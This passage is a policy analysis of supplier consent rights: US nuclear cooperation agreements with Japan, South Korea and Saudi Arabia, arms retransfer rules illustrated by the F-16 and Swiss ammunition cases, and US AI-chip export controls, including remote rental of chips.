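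The extension came amid concern about Japan's plutonium. Taro Kono, then foreign minister, called the agreement the foundation of Japan's nuclear industry and said that the country had to make concrete efforts to reduce its stock, according to the Associated Press (2018). Japan had about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2017. By the end of 2024 the stock had fallen only to about 44 tonnes by the government's count, with roughly four-fifths of it stored in Britain and France. At the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms per bomb, 44 tonnes would be enough for about 5,500 bombs. Japan had expected to use the plutonium as reactor fuel but has used far less than planned.

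### South Korea's commission

The 2015 agreement with South Korea starts from the same consent rights. It runs for twenty years from November 2015 and then for another five unless either government objects at least two years before the term ends. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, Obama (2015) noted that the agreement's main controls would continue after termination for as long as the material remained in the country and usable.

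South Korea did get some advance consents. It can examine used fuel in listed laboratories and separate radioactive isotopes there. It can pass on fresh low-enriched uranium and equipment to agreed countries, which matters because South Korea sells reactors abroad. It can also ship US-obligated used fuel overseas for reprocessing into new fuel, although it had no plans to do so when the Congressional Research Service described the terms in *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. But it cannot enrich US-obligated uranium, or reprocess US-obligated fuel at home, without further US consent.

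| Activity with US-obligated material | Japan, 1988 | South Korea, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium below 20 percent | Permitted by the agreement itself | Written agreement after talks in the commission |
| Reprocessing at home | Advance consent at listed plants | Joint studies, then written agreement |
| Sending used fuel abroad for reprocessing | Advance consent for listed plants | Advance consent |
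| Sending fresh low-enriched uranium to other countries | Advance consent for agreed countries | Advance consent for agreed countries |

*Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman* (2015) says the agreement sets out "pathways" to a possible decision on domestic enrichment and reprocessing. A High-Level Bilateral Commission, led by the US Deputy Secretary of Energy and a South Korean vice foreign minister, first examines whether a proposed method is technically feasible and economically viable, whether inspectors could monitor it, and whether the proliferation risk is acceptable. If the results are satisfactory, the commission can recommend consent, but the two governments must still agree in writing. The US Secretary of Energy has the final say on whether advance consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

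This was a compromise. Orta (2026), in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, recounts that South Korea wanted advance approval for both technologies and cited Japan as a precedent. American officials feared that agreeing would destroy a 1992 declaration in which North and South Korea had renounced enrichment and reprocessing plants. North Korea had already broken the declaration, but Washington hoped to hold it to those terms in future talks. The chief US negotiator, Robert Einhorn, described the American position as "not now" rather than "no, never".

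The pathway soon stalled. The commission started work in 2016 and met three times, most recently in August 2018. Its meetings lapsed as diplomats turned their attention to a dispute over reactor designs between the American company Westinghouse and South Korea's state nuclear operator. The joint study of electrochemical recycling, or pyroprocessing, ended on schedule without settling the question. South Korea's science ministry reported in 2021 that the findings on feasibility were largely inconclusive and that more research was needed.

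### The talks since 2025

President Trump met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet the following month, the United States supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, in line with the existing agreement (quoted in KEI's *Redefining the U.S.-ROK Partnership on Nuclear Technologies and Cybersecurity*, 2026). This was a marked change of attitude, but the United States did not give its consent. South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, told The Asia Business Daily that the two sides had broadly agreed and would need to discuss further how much to change the 2015 agreement.

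Lee later disclosed that Trump had also agreed to a 50-50 joint venture to process nuclear fuel in South Korea, according to The New York Sun's *American Nuclear Fuel Deal With Seoul Threatens To Raise Tensions*. Joint ownership would give the United States a say in running the plant as well as a right to approve its work. But the 2015 agreement would still require written consent for US-obligated material.

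At the same meeting, Trump approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines. The 2015 agreement forbids military use of anything it covers, so submarine fuel would need a separate legal arrangement. The plans also complicate any South Korean request to enrich uranium for power stations, because the same government wants reactors for its navy.

Formal negotiations on the summit's security and economic commitments opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). A month later, Yu (2026), a diplomatic correspondent for the Korean news agency Newspim, found that working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving far more slowly than expected. By November, delays in investments under the same deal were holding back nuclear cooperation, according to Ji (2026) in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*.

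### Saudi Arabia's conditional path to enrichment

The US–Saudi agreement signed in July 2026 also provides for a study before consent, although Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet. Trump submitted it without an exemption, so it must contain the standard US consent rights over retransfer and reprocessing. For enrichment, the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, quotes a clause allowing it "if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. A plant using American technology could enrich to five percent, or up to twenty after another study. The association objects that the agreement opens a route to enrichment without requiring the IAEA's stricter inspections, and that two letters on implementation remain secret. It also cites press reports that Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study is unfavorable.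 Before the text was public, Spencer and Twyford (2026) argued in *US-Saudi 123 Agreement Is Good for Energy Security, Nonproliferation, and Nuclear Safety* that Saudi Arabia had in effect promised not to enrich or reprocess until the United States agreed. That overstates the statutory consent right, which would not cover Saudi uranium enriched in a plant built without American help. On 23 July Trump made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, though the agreement contains no such condition. The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). It can take effect after ninety days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it.

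### What the United States gave up in Japan

Critics of advance consent argue that it gives away leverage, and the Japanese agreement shows they are right about day-to-day control. When the United States approves requests one at a time, it can stop a program by doing nothing. After 1988 it could stop Japan, an ally, only by consulting it and then declaring an exceptional case at the highest level. A president might do that if Japan left the NPT. The problem that arose was that Japan separated plutonium faster than it could use it, and a president would be very unlikely to declare an exceptional case over that.

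The size of the stock is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States was already approving Japanese shipments to Britain and France case by case before 1988, and plutonium accumulated anyway. Washington also kept some influence afterwards, since Japan's foreign minister publicly accepted the need to reduce the stock. But the reduction since then has been small, and a government that still approved each shipment could have asked for a larger one. A ceiling on the stock in the implementing agreement would have dealt with this problem without bringing back individual requests.

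In return, the United States got stricter terms for material and equipment already in Japan. Japan's previous agreement dated from 1968, ten years before Congress tightened section 123, and the new one applied the tightened requirements to those older items. If either government suspends the long-term consent for the older material, the new agreement governs it during the suspension only as far as the 1968 agreement did. The United States would therefore lose some of its newer rights over that material by suspending its consent.

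South Korea's history suggests that a supplier has leverage beyond its power to approve individual requests. In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee explored building nuclear weapons and tried to buy sensitive technology abroad. Orta describes how the United States brought him back to peaceful uses by threatening to end technical cooperation altogether, and South Korea joined the NPT in 1975. After consenting in advance to Japanese reprocessing, the United States could still make that kind of threat, but it had given up the smaller, more frequent pressure of case-by-case approval. That pressure is more useful against a slow accumulation of plutonium than against a sudden decision to build a bomb.

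### What withholding consent has cost in South Korea

Supporters of advance consent argue that a company cannot sensibly build a multibillion-dollar plant if another government might refuse permission to use it. South Korea's experience supports the concern about delay. Japan's agreement gives the United States thirty days to acknowledge a new plant, whereas South Korea's route to consent goes through a commission that did not meet for years. Shim (2025), in *Toward a Mutually Complementary Revision of the ROK-US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, called this a diplomatic stalemate and asked for blanket rights like Japan's.

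Some of the practical harm is less certain. Shim calls reprocessing arguably the only realistic way to reduce the volume of South Korea's high-level waste, and expects storage at the Kori power station to be full by 2026. Orta cites the operator's forecast that storage at Kori and another station, Hanbit, will fill up in the early 2030s. The operator is already designing dry storage casks and hopes for regulatory approval by 2027. The pyroprocessing study was inconclusive, so even immediate US consent would probably not have led to a working plant in time to relieve the storage pools.

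The case for domestic enrichment is stronger. South Korea imports all the enriched uranium for its 26 reactors, and in 2024 about 45 percent of it came from Russia. Yet there is little sign so far that the lack of US consent has led South Korean buyers to regard American suppliers as too unreliable to trade with. South Korea's nuclear operator signed a ten-year contract in 2025 to buy enriched uranium from the American company Centrus, and has explored investing in US enrichment plants.

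The resentment over unequal treatment is easier to demonstrate. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) made the complaint after the Saudi signing, and Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, noted that South Koreans were following the agreement closely. South Korea has accepted the stricter IAEA inspections that Saudi Arabia refused, and it has run reactors for decades. But neither country has advance consent to enrich. Both need a study or consultation and then a written agreement, so the Saudi text is a better precedent for American willingness to consider enrichment than for the blanket approval that South Korea wants.

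The comparison with Japan is closer. In *A PEST Analysis Based on the U.S.–Japan Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank, for researchers at a South Korean state institute, about why the two countries differ. They point to Japan's long experience with reprocessing and plutonium fuel, and to its settled public opposition to nuclear weapons, whereas South Korean opinion shifts with the threat from the North. They insist that these differences do not make South Korea a less reliable partner.

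Some of these differences justify caution. Japan already had a reprocessing plant in 1988, so consent let an existing industry continue, but in South Korea it would help create one. Support for a South Korean bomb is also relevant to how the country might one day use separated plutonium. But South Korea cannot remove the threat from North Korea by behaving well, and a buyer that sees no way to qualify for advance consent has little reason to accept the distinction.

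South Korea has reason to bargain. Shim urged Seoul to use its ability to build reactors on time and on budget, which the United States badly needs, to obtain better trade terms and a revised agreement. Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, reported that an American official has since described Korean companies as "almost mandatory" partners in the US nuclear expansion. The same official said that the 2015 agreement did not prevent Korean companies from taking part. The longer the United States withholds consent, the more of its other dealings with South Korea the dispute can affect. An agreed minute to Japan's agreement is meant to prevent that by forbidding either government to use the consent provisions for commercial advantage.

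The United Arab Emirates obtained a different kind of protection when it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009. Its terms must be no less favorable than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East, and it can ask for talks on amending its agreement if a neighbor gets a better one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). The UAE will have a strong case for requesting such talks if the Saudi agreement takes effect.

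## Third-party transfer consent under the Arms Export Control Act

Buyers of American weapons normally have to ask the State Department to approve each transfer. They rarely get a standing approval comparable to the one Japan has relied on for almost forty years.

The rule comes from section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, codified as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* (22 U.S.C. 2753). Section 3(a) covers defense articles (weapons and other military items) and defense services (such as training or repair). The consent right rests on two promises by the buyer. One limits who may hold the equipment, and the other limits what anyone may use it for.

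### Holding a weapon and using it

Under the possession promise, the buyer needs the President's consent to transfer "title to, or possession of," what it received to anyone other than its own officers, employees or agents. A government that sold its American helicopters to a bank and leased them back would need consent because the bank would have title, even though the government's air force would still fly them. The government would also need consent to lend them to a neighboring country for a month, because it would give up possession while keeping title.

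DSCA, the Pentagon's arms sales agency, defines "agent" as "freight forwarder only", so a company that repairs helicopters for a defense ministry does not count as the ministry's agent, though it might in ordinary usage. When a buyer wants to transfer equipment to a private firm, the State Department seeks assurances from both the firm and the government with legal authority over it. The department may not require a request if the sale document names the firm as a prime contractor and the US government has hired it to support that sale.

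The purpose promise is "not to use or permit the use of" the equipment "for purposes other than those for which furnished". Section 4 of the Act lists the general purposes for which the United States may sell arms, including legitimate self-defense and internal security, and a sale agreement can set narrower ones. A country that bought fighters for self-defense and used them to invade a neighbor would break the purpose promise even if it kept all the aircraft. If it gave the fighters to an ally that was defending itself, it would break the possession promise but arguably not the purpose promise.

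DSCA's examples of a change of purpose include putting a weapon in a museum and converting equipment to commercial use. Stripping a vehicle for parts also counts if the parts leave the control of the ministry that owned them.

Congress wrote the two promises at different times. It added the purpose promise in 1973, five years after the original Act, and the coverage of training and services in 1976, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*.

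The clause on breaches covers some uses that these promises do not. Under section 3(c), a buyer can lose US credits for "permitting any use" of its equipment by an outsider without consent. The possession promise does not mention use by outsiders, and the purpose promise covers it only if the purpose changes. If a foreign officer flies a routine patrol in the buyer's own aircraft, under the buyer's command, the buyer still has title and, on most views, possession, and the purpose is the same.

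Section 3(c) applies only when a country has violated an agreement, so the better reading is that outside use counts if the sale agreement forbids it, although Congress may have thought of such use as a form of transfer. Countries that receive American weapons as gifts must expressly promise not to allow outside use, but whether a buyer has made that promise depends on its sale agreement.

The penalties apply only to violations that are substantial, either in quantity or in the gravity of their consequences. Even after finding that a country misused its weapons, the President can let cash sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm US security, unless Congress has declared the country ineligible. A country becomes eligible again once the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the country's assurances that it won't recur. Congress hears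 about more transfers than misuses because the President must immediately report any unapproved transfer, however small, but must report misuse only if it may be a substantial violation.

### The test for consent

Before approving the transfer of a weapon to another country, the President must be satisfied that "the United States itself would transfer" it there. Otherwise, a country that Washington had turned down could buy the same weapon second-hand from an American ally.

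The test is hypothetical, so the United States need not have sold the weapon to the new recipient before or plan to do so now. Even if a transfer passes the test, the President can still refuse consent for other reasons. Section 3 lists no factors for deciding what the United States "would" do, so an administration can change the answer by changing its policy. The nuclear rules give officials much less discretion because they include tests of proliferation risk and timely warning.

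The test is also narrower than the consent right. It applies only to transfers of weapons, munitions, military aircraft and vessels, and other "implements of war" to another country. The statute has no equivalent test for a transfer to a private company or a change of purpose, so the State Department decides those cases by its own criteria.

For the more significant items on the US Munitions List, the government's list of controlled military goods, the law also requires either that the current owner agree to make the item militarily useless before handing it over, or that the next owner promise in writing not to pass it on without US consent. The US therefore keeps its right of consent when the item changes owners, as it does with nuclear fuel.

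The State Department asks for broader assurances than this, covering end use and security as well as later transfers, and it generally refuses to negotiate their wording. Some governments have signed "blanket assurances" in advance for everything they might receive from other US partners. These save paperwork, but the United States must still consent to each transfer.

Congress also reviews large transfers. The threshold is US$14 million for major defense equipment and US$50 million for anything else. It rises to US$25 million and US$100 million for transfers to NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. These figures refer to the original purchase price, so a forty-year-old aircraft is valued at what it cost new. Congress then has thirty days, or fifteen for transfers to those countries, to pass a joint resolution against the transfer. The President can waive the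 waiting period by declaring an emergency.

DSCA's manual is stricter than the statute here because it requires officials to wait thirty days regardless of the recipient. Sending equipment abroad temporarily for repair is exempt from the notice to Congress but still requires consent.

### One approval for a group of buyers

The nearest equivalent to Japan's facility lists is an arrangement for European countries that buy American weapons together. Under DSCA's *Policy Memorandum 25-64* (2025), one country or a NATO organization acts as "lead nation" and buys the weapons from the United States. Its request names every country that may receive them and how many each will get. The State Department approves the first transfer to those recipients as part of the sale, but the lead nation must collect signed assurances from each one before it delivers anything.

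After that, the group can ask for a blanket retransfer authorization. Under it, if Belgium and Norway had bought missiles through the same sale, Belgium could transfer some of its missiles to Norway without a new request, and the lead nation would include the transfer in its quarterly report to the State Department.

Even with this authorization, transfers above the thresholds for notifying Congress, transfers outside the group and changes of purpose need separate consent. A country that joins the purchase later needs its own approval. Transfers of the most sensitive weapons require a US inspection of the recipient's storage site and a separate State Department memorandum.

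Members also have to keep these weapons separate from similar ones they bought on their own. Each missile has a serial number, so it can remain subject to the conditions under which its owner bought it. Nuclear suppliers cannot ask for the same separation once uranium has been through a shared plant.

### American parts in foreign weapons

When an American company sells weapons directly to a foreign customer, the consent requirement comes from section 123.9 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The current text is in *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations. The export license states an end user, an end use and a destination. Anyone who wants to resell, transfer or dispose of the item in a way that changes any of these must first get written approval from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade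 Controls.

For significant military equipment, the foreign buyer and the end user also sign a certificate promising not to resell the goods or send them out of the country without approval. If the end user is a private company, its government signs only if the directorate requires it. That signature gives a commercial sale a government promise much like the one in section 3.

The seller must state on the invoice that the restrictions apply to the goods "in their original form or after being incorporated into other items". For example, a South Korean company that builds an armored vehicle with an American gunsight needs US approval to sell the vehicle to Egypt, unless an exemption applies. This is true even if the sight is a tiny fraction of the vehicle's value, because section 123.9 sets no minimum American share.

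One exemption would cover a sale of the same vehicle to the Polish government. American parts inside a foreign weapon can go to NATO governments and to Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea without prior approval, provided the company notifies the directorate within thirty days. The exemption does not apply if the part is significant military equipment or is on the international list of missile technology, or if the original license ruled out the transfer. Section 3(b) of the Act makes a similar exception for parts that the US government sold.

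Foreign manufacturers therefore have a reason to avoid American parts even when a domestic substitute costs more. The United States gets some control over weapons it did not build, but its competitors can advertise that theirs can be resold without American consent. A rule that covered every later use of a component would give manufacturers more reason to avoid American parts, which may explain why the exemption is widest for close allies and minor parts.

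A change of destination needs approval, which raised the question of whether a country must get consent to take its licensed weapons on an exercise abroad, even though nobody else receives them. The State Department has since adopted a rule, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized, that such a deployment is not a retransfer if the weapons stay in the possession of the force approved to hold them and the end use and end user do not change. In this situation at least, the department treats possession and use as more important than location.

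### Passing on training and technical data

A buyer can retransfer a service as well as an object. If the United States trains a Danish pilot and that pilot teaches the same course to a third country's air force, Denmark has passed on American training. Section 3 covers this in the same words as aircraft. The State Department must also consent to the transfer of technical data such as maintenance manuals, even if the buyer keeps the machine they describe.

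In commercial trade, the State Department controls services mainly by approving them in advance. An American company needs this approval before it trains foreign forces or helps a foreign firm build a weapon, and it usually gets it by submitting an agreement that sets out the terms between the two sides. A later transfer of the service also needs approval from the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls.

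The law treats equipment and training alike, but the United States is far less likely to notice a breach when the buyer passes on training. American inspectors can check missiles against a list of serial numbers, but they have no such list for training, and a pilot who has learned a tactic still knows it after leaving the air force.

### F-16s for Ukraine

Ukraine spent months asking for F-16 fighters, and according to FlightGlobal, Washington steadily resisted. European air forces had plenty of F-16s but could not send them without US consent, because the aircraft were subject to third-party transfer controls.

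President Biden endorsed F-16 training for Ukrainian pilots in May 2023, and by mid-July Denmark and the Netherlands were leading a coalition to provide it. The two governments then asked Washington for assurances about the aircraft, according to Militarnyi's *US approves transfer of F-16 fighter jets to Ukraine*. On 17 August, a US official told Reuters (2023) that the United States had assured them it would expedite approval of their transfer requests once the pilots were trained.

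Secretary of State Antony Blinken had written to his Danish and Dutch counterparts to express full support for the transfer and for "the training of Ukrainian pilots by qualified F-16 instructors". *US approves sending F-16s to Ukraine from Denmark and Netherlands* quotes from a copy of the letter. The letter therefore covered both the aircraft and the training, the two things section 3 controls.

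In the letter, the United States only promised to approve the transfer, though many headlines reported that it had already done so. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's own news service in *U.S. Open to Training Ukrainian F-16 Pilots if Needed*, more carefully reported that the United States had "signaled its willingness" to approve it. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that once training was complete, the United States would be prepared to approve the transfer "in consultation with Congress" (quoted by Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023).

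Relying on this promise, Denmark and the Netherlands announced in a joint communiqué on 20 August that they would give Ukraine F-16s, as Jennings (2023) reported for the defense publication Janes. Denmark promised 19 aircraft and the Netherlands eventually 24. In July 2024 the American, Danish and Dutch leaders said the transfer was under way, and President Zelensky presented the first F-16s in Ukraine on 4 August, almost a year after Blinken's letter.

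The sequence suggests that the result of the legal test depends in practice on the administration's policy. Section 3 did not change between the months of resistance and the letter of August 2023. The administration changed its view of whether Ukraine should have F-16s, and therefore its answer to whether the United States "would" supply them, though it did not have to send any of its own.

The consent right let the United States veto the transfer of aircraft that two other governments had bought, maintained and wanted to give away. It also let the United States put training before delivery. The training would have taken months in any case, so the formal approval probably caused little of the delay after August 2023. Training time is a weaker excuse for the earlier refusal to commit, because pilots could have started learning sooner if their governments had known that aircraft would follow.

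### Swiss ammunition in German stocks

Switzerland refused a much smaller request in the spring of 2022 and again that November. Germany was giving Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft tanks and asked to pass on about 12,400 rounds of 35-millimeter ammunition for them, which had come from Switzerland. A single Gepard, firing around 1,100 rounds a minute, would use that up in roughly eleven minutes of continuous fire.

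Germany had to ask because Swiss law required buyers to promise not to re-export war materiel without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused for two reasons. The War Materiel Act barred exports to a country involved in an international armed conflict, and Switzerland would not let Germany deliver what a Swiss company could not have delivered directly. The government also relied on the law of neutrality, under which a neutral state that restricts arms exports must treat both sides in a war equally. On that view, consent for Ukraine would have required similar treatment for Russia.

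The Swiss reasoning closely resembles the American test, since each government asked whether it would supply the recipient itself. The Biden administration could change its answer with a letter, but the Swiss government believed that its own legislation and the country's neutrality left it no choice, however much it sympathized with the request.

Germany responded by ordering 300,000 rounds in early 2023 from the German arms company Rheinmetall, which set up a new production line in Germany and began deliveries that September. The order was about 24 times the size of the request that Switzerland had refused. The refusal protected Swiss neutrality as the Swiss government understood it, but it did not keep 35-millimeter ammunition out of the war for long.

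Swiss voters approved an amendment to the War Materiel Act in a referendum on 29 November 2026, with 54.3 percent in favor, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Parliament had sought for years to relax the rules, partly to keep the arms industry competitive. The amendment makes exports easier to 36 partner states, including the United States, Japan and several European countries. Buyers will no longer need Swiss consent for every re-export, but the government can still demand a promise not to re-export when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it.

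The amendment does not open a direct route to Ukraine, because Swiss companies still may not deliver to a country at war unless it is one of the 36 (Keaten, 2026, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*). In Germany, Hödl (2026, *Referendum mit Abstand gewonnen*) expected Rheinmetall to benefit more than Ukraine. A partner state that buys new ammunition without signing a promise could pass it on without asking. But ammunition bought earlier under a signed promise presumably stays subject to it unless Switzerland releases the buyer. Much will depend on how often the government still asks for the promise, and the practical details remain open (Bernet, 2026, *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport*).

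President Guy Parmelin defended the change on commercial as well as diplomatic grounds. He argued that Swiss arms companies could not survive on domestic orders alone, so they had to stay in their partners' supply chains and make themselves indispensable. About four-fifths of Swiss military exports go to other European countries, whose governments might want to help a neighbor at war. Opponents feared that Swiss weapons would end up in conflict zones, which some supporters wanted to allow.

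A supplier can refuse retransfers without losing its customers as long as they would find it hard to switch. The United States accounted for 42 percent of world arms exports from 2021 to 2025, while Switzerland ranked twentieth, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited by Keaten. Germany could replace Swiss ammunition within about a year, but it could not have replaced an American fighter so easily, because an air force that changes aircraft also has to change its training, spare parts and weapons.

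### When the buyer keeps the radar and shares the data

In both the F-16 and ammunition cases, one government wanted to give physical goods to another. Section 3 is much less clear when a buyer keeps its equipment and another country benefits from it. Suppose country A has bought an American air-defense radar. Its neighbor, country B, is under missile attack and wants to know what the radar detects.

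| Arrangement | Possession promise | Purpose promise | Outside use, if the sale agreement forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telephones B to warn of a missile | Kept | Probably kept | Probably no breach |
| A sends B a live feed, and B aims its own missiles with it | Kept | Depends on the purpose in the sale agreement | Arguable |
| B's officers operate the radar from A's control room | Probably kept | Depends on the purpose in the sale agreement | Breach |
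| A hands the radar over to B | Broken | Depends on the purpose in the sale agreement | Breach |

The Act's text requires consent for the last arrangement, because A has given up possession of the radar. It almost settles that the first arrangement does not need consent, because A still holds the radar and is using it to look for missiles, its intended purpose, and B has received only a telephone call.

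It is harder to say whether the live feed means that B is "using" A's radar, because section 3 doesn't define the word. Someone might say that it does, since B's missile crews depend on the radar every minute. But the crews cannot turn it, switch it off or choose what area it scans, and a person who listens to a weather forecast is not usually said to use the weather station. The purpose promise doesn't settle the matter either, because its scope depends on the sale agreement. Helping B shoot down missiles may fall outside the agreed purpose if that is A's own self-defense, but the feed is probably within it if the purpose is regional defense.

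A nuclear-style clause would avoid this difficulty by covering what the buyer makes with the equipment. Section 3 covers defense articles "produced in a cooperative project", meaning a joint program between the United States and its allies, but it does not generally cover what a buyer produces with a weapon bought from the United States. Radar data that A collects is therefore closer to the electricity from an American-supplied reactor, which A could share without consent, than to the reactor's plutonium, which A could not.

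The comparison is imperfect because data can reveal secrets about the machine that produced it. From a detailed feed, an expert might work out the radar's range or how it copes with jamming. Section 3(a)(3) requires the buyer to protect American equipment about as well as the United States does, and governments normally sign separate agreements on classified information. If A shared a feed that exposed how the radar works, it could break those obligations even if it kept its promises about possession and purpose. Sharing a map of incoming missiles, with the technical detail removed, would be much less risky for A.

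The State Department also has practical ways to control sharing. A live military feed usually needs encrypted radios at both ends. If B's equipment comes from A's American stock, A needs consent to transfer it. DSCA's questionnaire for such requests includes questions about how the recipient will protect and control the encryption and, for electronic warfare and signals intelligence systems, whether the owner will remove the contents of the database before the transfer. So the United States may be able to stop the feed by refusing consent to transfer the radios, without deciding whether B is "using" the radar.

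NATO countries have shared air-defense data from American sensors for decades, which is good evidence that the United States does not regard every feed shared between allies as a third-party transfer. We can infer little from this about what would happen if A sent the feed to a government that the United States distrusted. Unless the sale agreement covered such sharing, the United States would have to argue about the meaning of "use" and "purpose", because of the same ambiguity that lets allies cooperate without paperwork.

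One provision of the arms regulations avoids part of the problem. Under section 123.8, giving a foreign person "registration or control" of a military aircraft, vessel or satellite counts as an export, wherever the craft is. Control is the natural test for a satellite, since nobody can take physical possession of it in orbit and its operator directs it by radio. The operator would need approval to give a foreign company command of the satellite, even though nothing would move. On the wording of section 123.8 alone, selling that company the satellite's pictures would not count as an export, because the operator would still be in control.

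## Chip re-export rules and why renting fell outside them

Under the US arms regulations, giving a foreign company control of a satellite counts as an export even if the satellite doesn't move. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover AI chips, had no such rule for computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered that a customer who ran programs on a distant machine had not received the machine. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that no one could sell to it without a US license. The remote-access rule of November 2026 changed this.

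### One server, three owners

The EAR apply to exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover some disclosures of information inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the engineer has exported the code to China. No similar rule treats letting a foreigner use a machine as an export.

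Most goods can go to most countries without a license. For advanced AI chips, the main license requirements between late 2023 and late 2026 came from a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) rule that widened the agency's first chip controls, of October 2022. Sellers needed a license to export to three groups of countries, which the United States lists because of national security concerns, missile concerns or an arms embargo, though some close partners on those lists were exempt. BIS's default was to refuse applications for Macau and the embargoed countries, including China, and to approve the rest.

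The 2023 rule also began requiring a license to supply companies elsewhere that had a parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and applications for these licenses got no presumption of approval.

Suppose a company in Texas builds a server around eight advanced chips and sells it in 2024 to a hosting company in Kuala Lumpur. The next year the Malaysian company sells it to a firm in Bangkok, which later sells it to another company in the same city. The Texan manufacturer has no part in the second and third sales, but US rules still apply because the EAR cover American goods wherever they are. Each seller has to work out whether it needs a license. Neither Malaysia nor Thailand was on the 2023 lists, so whether a sale needed a license depended on the buyer.

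| Event | Category in the EAR | License if the buyer or customer is locally owned | License if it has a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas company sells the server to a company in Malaysia | Export | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company sells it to a company in Bangkok | Re-export | No | Yes |
| Bangkok company sells it to another company in the city | In-country transfer | No | Yes |
| The last owner rents out time on it over the internet | None | No | No |

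These answers assume that nobody has a forbidden purpose, such as weapons work, and describe the rules as BIS enforced them until November 2026. Since then, the first two sales would have needed a license because of the destination alone. Before that, a Chinese-owned company in Bangkok would have needed a US license to buy the server from its neighbor, but it could have rented all eight chips from the same neighbor without one for as long as it liked.

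A change of end use is enough to make an in-country transfer, even if nobody sells or hands over the item. If the last owner stopped hosting websites and used the server to design missiles, the end use would have changed while the machine stayed in its rack. A rental is arguably a transfer too, since somebody new is using the server. But the EAR defines an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A company that rents the server uses it in the ordinary sense but never receives it.

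### Chips made outside the United States

The Texan server was easy to classify because it was American. Chips made in Taiwan can go straight to Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS regulates them mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how an item was made.

The rule applies only when two conditions are met. A chip meets the first if its maker used certain American technology or software directly, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Leading chip factories all depend on American tools, so advanced chips normally meet this condition. The second concerns the chip's destination or recipient. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS extended its controls to any firm in the world that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications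 company. The 2023 rule applied this approach for advanced chips to its whole list of restricted countries. If a distributor in Singapore sold a Taiwanese-made chip to a buyer in Kazakhstan, the sale came under US rules even though no American took part.

Under a second rule, the EAR cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. For some sensitive items, any controlled American content is enough. A part counts only if it would need its own license for that destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a machine for US$300,000 that contains US$90,000 of such parts, the American share is 30 percent and the EAR apply. With US$60,000 of such parts, the share would be 20 percent, and this rule would not apply to sales to most countries.

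Makers of foreign weapons get no such allowance. For AI chips, the content rule matters less than the production rule, because a designer can replace an American component much more easily than a factory can replace its American tools.

These rules are hard for a second-hand buyer in Bangkok to follow. One company commenting on the 2022 controls told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that many firms would either not know whether they were complying or would refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed that the controls were so complex, but it simplified some of the calculations and added five new "red flags" to help sellers recognize suspicious orders.

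Both rules expand the set of objects that the United States controls, but not the list of acts that need consent. A chip that came under the EAR because of the Taiwanese factory that made it was therefore as easy to rent out as one made in Texas.

### The letter of January 2009

BIS's position on renting goes back to October 2008, when a single cloud company asked whether it was exporting anything. The company explained that customers used its computers over the internet to store data or run programs. It offered both cloud computing and "grid" computing, which loosely links scattered machines, and it could not see what application a customer was running.

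The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in January that providing computing capacity was a service not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The regulations covered items, and the customer could use the machine without receiving any item.

A provider could rent out a supercomputer without a license but still need one for other things it supplied with the service. Giving customers a program to connect with was an export unless the program was publicly available. Providing unpublished manuals or technical help in using the system was also an export.

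The company also asked about the customer's results. Under the EAR, the "exporter" is the person in the United States who, as a main party to the deal, has authority over sending an item abroad. BIS reasoned that the customer was the main party because it gained most from taking the results home. But a foreign customer was outside the United States, so it could not be the exporter. The provider was not the exporter either, unless it was acting as the customer's agent. This reasoning spared cloud companies from inspecting every file that left their machines. It also meant that a foreign customer could take home whatever it had computed, and nobody in the transaction would have an exporter's duties.

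Since the service was outside the EAR, BIS added, the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

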